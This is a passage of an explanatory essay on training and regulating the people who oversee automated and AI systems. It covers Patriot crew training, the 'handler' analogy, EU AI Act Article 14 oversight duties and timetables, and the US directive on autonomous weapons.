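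Critics object that the study was observational and that other things changed at the same time. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex could not remove. Detection with AI in the second period was lower than unaided detection in the first, which is surprising for a tool meant to increase detection. A change in workload or patients could explain both this and the fall in unaided detection, although a loss of skill could also have affected examinations with AI.

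Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become less attentive when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse. Researchers could run a stronger test by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then having them all examine comparable recordings unaided. Repeating the test after the doctors had all worked without AI for a while would help show whether they had lost skill or only changed their habits.

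### A syllabus for operators

The evidence supports some parts of a training programme better than others:

| Part of the syllabus | What trainees do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | See each important kind of failure happen | Small experiments; the benefit may not extend to other kinds |
| Independent evidence | Find and use a source that the fault has not affected | Accident records; no direct trial among those described here |
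| Unannounced faults | Handle varied faults without knowing when or whether they will come | A small experiment with pilots |
| Full takeovers | Take control and continue until the system is in a safe state | Drivers respond faster with repetition; less evidence on quality |
| Regular manual work | Do the whole task unaided, including the thinking | Observational and cross-sectional studies |
| Testing to a standard | Reach a set catch rate without too many false alarms | Reasoned from Patriot tests; feedback helped programmers |

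For example, a Patriot crew could train for an hour with 60 friendly aircraft and two missiles on the screen. In some sessions, the software would give one of the aircraft a missile symbol, and its IFF would not respond. The crew would have a minute to notice that the track was following a published return route or to ask a controller about it. In other sessions, the same symbol would mark a real missile, so rejecting it would be a mistake. The instructor would then ask what evidence each person had used and whether it was independent.

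Testing whether a crew can reject false targets takes many cases, as does a test with errors planted in code. A crew that rejects only 70% of false targets still has about a 34% chance of rejecting all three in a three-target test. To show with 95% confidence that a crew rejects more than 90%, an examiner would need 29 correct rejections in a row, which would take more than half a year at one false target a week. Hawley reports that Patriot operators do not stay in their jobs long enough to become truly proficient, and 11 of the 20 soldiers who tried the decision trainer had been in their jobs for six months or less. An army that wants to train to this standard therefore has to keep operators in their jobs longer as well as change its courses.

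Regular manual work should also match the skill the operator needs. A doctor could read some scans without AI, and a pilot could navigate for part of a simulator session without a map. Patriot crews cannot intercept a ballistic missile by hand because the process is too fast and complex, but they can practise classifying tracks before seeing the software's label, which exercises the judgement they are there to provide.

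### Handlers for opaque AI

Trainees can practise handling failure modes only if someone can list them, which is difficult for a learned system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that professionals who work with such systems in medicine or war should see themselves as handlers, like people who work with dogs, rather than as users. Wood argues that this would change what people expect of the machine and clarify the human's responsibility for its actions.

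The proposal draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, which divides trust into several parts. Trusting a system to be capable and reliable is different from trusting it to be sincere and ethical. Wood gives the example of a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians. Patriot shows that reliability must also be judged separately for each task. It was very good at intercepting missiles and much worse at recognising friendly aircraft, but its success at interception encouraged crews to trust its identifications too.

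The analogy with dog handling works well for how operators learn what to expect from a system. A handler does not need to know how a dog recognises a scent, but can learn through practice when the dog is dependable and when heat or noise distracts it. Hawley similarly wants crews to build trust gradually, from experience in particular situations. A handler also trains with the dog, so an examiner can test them as a pair. Organisations could likewise test an operator and an AI system together instead of certifying each separately.

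Wood accepts that machines differ from animals and offers the comparison as a starting point. Some differences would affect training a great deal. A dog changes slowly, but a company can replace an AI model overnight, so an operator's experience with the old version may be misleading. A handler can often see that a dog is tired or confused, while an AI's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. Thousands of copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once, and no individual handler would see the pattern.

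A certificate for operating an AI system should therefore specify the model version. If the model changes substantially, the certificate should be invalid until the operator passes new tests. Operators also need failure reports from everyone using the same model.

Calling someone a "handler" could also make them responsible for a system they cannot control. A dog handler can hold the dog back with a lead. The officer who asked for launchers to be ready had formal authority over the batteries but did not realise that the order would make them fire. Before holding a handler responsible, an organisation should check that the person can predict what each command will do and has time to stop the system.

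Wood ultimately wants professionals to treat these systems as collaborators, which calls for more caution. Patriot crews already trusted a machine that had performed well too much, and thinking of it as a colleague might have made it even harder for them to question its label. The more useful part of the handler idea is the long period of supervised practice before anyone relies on the pair in danger.

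## What the law requires of human overseers

Armies and hospitals can largely decide how to train the people who supervise their machines, but the European Union will soon set part of the standard. Its AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and law enforcement. In the United States, a Defense Department directive sets requirements for the people who operate autonomous weapons.

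### Five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the EU rule, lists five abilities that a high-risk system must give its overseers. Most of them concern judging information:

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Oversight task |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect anomalies | Judging information |
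| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Judging information |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Judging information |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Steering back within safe limits |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Takeover, as far as stopping |

Clause (a) asks a lot of an individual, since most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice the AI's decline.

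Clause (b) requires only that overseers be aware of automation bias, so an employer might meet its wording with one slide in a training course. The trial of AI-trained physicians suggested that people can be aware of this bias and still be unable to resist it.

Clause (c) refers to the tools available for interpreting the output. These may include the system's own explanation, which is not independent evidence. None of the five clauses requires the overseer to have independent evidence.

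Clause (d) gives the overseer the power to override the system, but people may hesitate to use it. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that existing systems penalise the person who can override them. An employer that counts overrides as lost productivity would penalise overseers in this way.

The words "safe state" in clause (e) rule out a stop button that leaves the system in danger, as the 737 MAX's cutout switches did. But the clause does not cover what happens after the system stops. If a hospital switches off an AI that decides which emergency patients to treat first, nurses have to make those decisions again, perhaps after years without practice. Article 14 does not explicitly require that the nurses still be able to make them.

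Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Unlike the UN rule for automated lane keeping, it sets no minimum time for people to respond, but a regulator could reasonably conclude that a measure is unsuitable if people have no time to use it.

### What providers and deployers owe

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support, according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide to the Act.

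Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications. The provider could design a screen that shows each application beside its score and lets a recruiter reject the score. The company would have to train the recruiter and give them the authority to disagree. If the company allowed only 20 seconds per application, the recruiter would not have time to use the evidence on the screen. Even a well-trained recruiter would lack the evidence to judge a score if the provider's screen showed nothing else.

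A deployer also can't assume that the person it appoints does the checking. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

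The second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But if one false match in five is a lookalike that fools everyone, the second reviewer prevents no errors. Two people comparing the same pair of photographs are probably closer to the second case. An identity document or a fingerprint would be better evidence than another look at the photographs.

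The rule also makes it harder to confirm true matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of them and the errors are independent, 19% of true matches will be rejected by at least one of the two reviewers. That is acceptable if the alternative is to stop an innocent person, but less so in a search for a missing child.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so any country that uses this exception should require some other independent check.

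### The new timetable

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the National Law Review, this amendment entered into force on 27 July. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Slovenia's regulator confirms this date in AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.
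- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery. This date appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

A diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device may have until August 2028 to comply, while a hospital's recruitment software must comply by December 2027.

### Checklists and measured tests

The delay also gives standards bodies more time to decide how to test oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, name two documents then in preparation: a Trustworthiness Framework from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and an international draft, ISO/IEC CD 42105. They expected tests to fall between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers.

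An assessor might use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, or that someone has told the overseer about automation bias. This is easy to do, but it can't show whether the overseer catches errors. An experiment could test that by having overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record which bad outputs the overseers notice and whether they override them correctly. Such tests need specialists, and the results may not apply to other workplaces. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them after it updates the AI or changes its staff.

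Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results are unclear. It may be better to choose the method separately for each clause. An inspector can check a stop button by pressing it and seeing what state the system ends up in. Finding out whether people detect anomalies and resist automation bias requires measurement, for example with a seeded-error test.

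Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards. Small firms may instead avoid a useful system if they can't tell whether using it would break the law.

A required catch rate alone would not solve this, because overseers can also override correct decisions. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 2% are wrong, and its overseers catch 60% of the errors. They correct 1,200 decisions and miss 800. If they also wrongly override 5% of the 98,000 correct decisions, they add 4,900 errors, and the total rises from 2,000 to 5,700. A regulator would need to know both rates, along with the number and seriousness of the errors that remain.

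Some errors are also hard to plant in a test because people disagree about what counts as one. A diagnosis is usually either right or wrong, but fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so two competent overseers may disagree about whether rejecting a loan application was an error. Regulators could still require deployers to measure how often overseers catch clear errors and to state which definition of fairness their overseers apply.

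### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and it does not always require a person in the loop. Its three main categories differ in what the operator does:

| Category | Operator's role |
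|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Other autonomous | May have no further part once the weapon is active |

The directive is more specific than Article 14 about preparing operators. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgement with the system, and must review the training periodically so that operators understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Before most kinds of autonomous weapon enter service, three senior officials must verify that the training and displays have been shown to work. This is closer to a measured test than anything in Article 14, but neither sets a catch rate.

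Several requirements address failures like those of the Patriot crews. The display must make clear which actions the operator takes and which the system takes, information that the officer who asked in 2003 for launchers to be ready didn't have. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's AI principles require the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or request further input from the operator.

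However, the three-official review does not apply to supervised systems that defend bases with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the targets are objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify. Such systems still need testing and trained operators, but they skip the review that would examine both together. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

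Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the review, even if software finds and ranks the targets, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. An operator who approves every suggestion within seconds might formally meet this condition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover software that selects targets and directs other weapons. That would bring more of this software under review, but the department would still need to decide when a quick approval counts as a human selection.

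### A directive under revision

The directive dates from 2012, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of the renamed U.S. Department of War, still showed the 2023 version. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there were no public reports of a replacement.

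A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid update if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. AI systems change faster than the old directive did, so an annual review could help if it took account of incidents and test results. But it could weaken the training requirements if each revision were mainly meant to get weapons into service sooner.

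Existing rules have limited force. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Whether overseers mainly absorb blame

A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This is right, since a court can't hold software responsible. But it leaves open how to divide responsibility between an operator with a few seconds to decide and the commanders who chose the system, the training and the staffing.

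Critics think organisations often leave the overseer with the blame. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare "human in the loop" to greenwashing, because the phrase reassures the public without explaining what the human does. They quote Ben Green's charge that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. They also point out that some rights under EU data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Organisations therefore have a legal reason to add a reviewer, even one who changes nothing. Britain's data protection regulator tries to prevent this by insisting that human input be meaningful.

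Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision-making tasks. The combination lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained when it was not. Comparing the pair with the better of the two is a demanding test, and average accuracy is a poor guide to rare, serious failures, which may be the main reason to keep an overseer. But the review undermines the assumption that adding a person makes decisions safer, especially as AI improves.

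Article 14 partly answers the critics because it places its duties on organisations. The provider must make effective oversight possible, but the overseer is not required to succeed every time. Langer and colleagues likewise treat oversight as depending on the technology, how overseers are chosen and trained, and their working conditions. On this view, if an overseer misses an error after six hours of repetitive approvals, that may be evidence that the employer designed the job badly.

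Whether an overseer is blamed for a missed error depends on what an investigator can prove. The system usually records who approved a decision, but it may not record that the person had 300 others to review that day. The employer can produce a training certificate, while the overseer has little evidence that the task was impossible. Measuring how often overseers catch planted errors would make this fairer. If most trained colleagues miss similar errors under the same workload, disciplining one of them for missing a real error will not fix the problem. Individual blame is more reasonable when the person had the evidence, time and authority to act, as the second officer of the *Royal Majesty* did.
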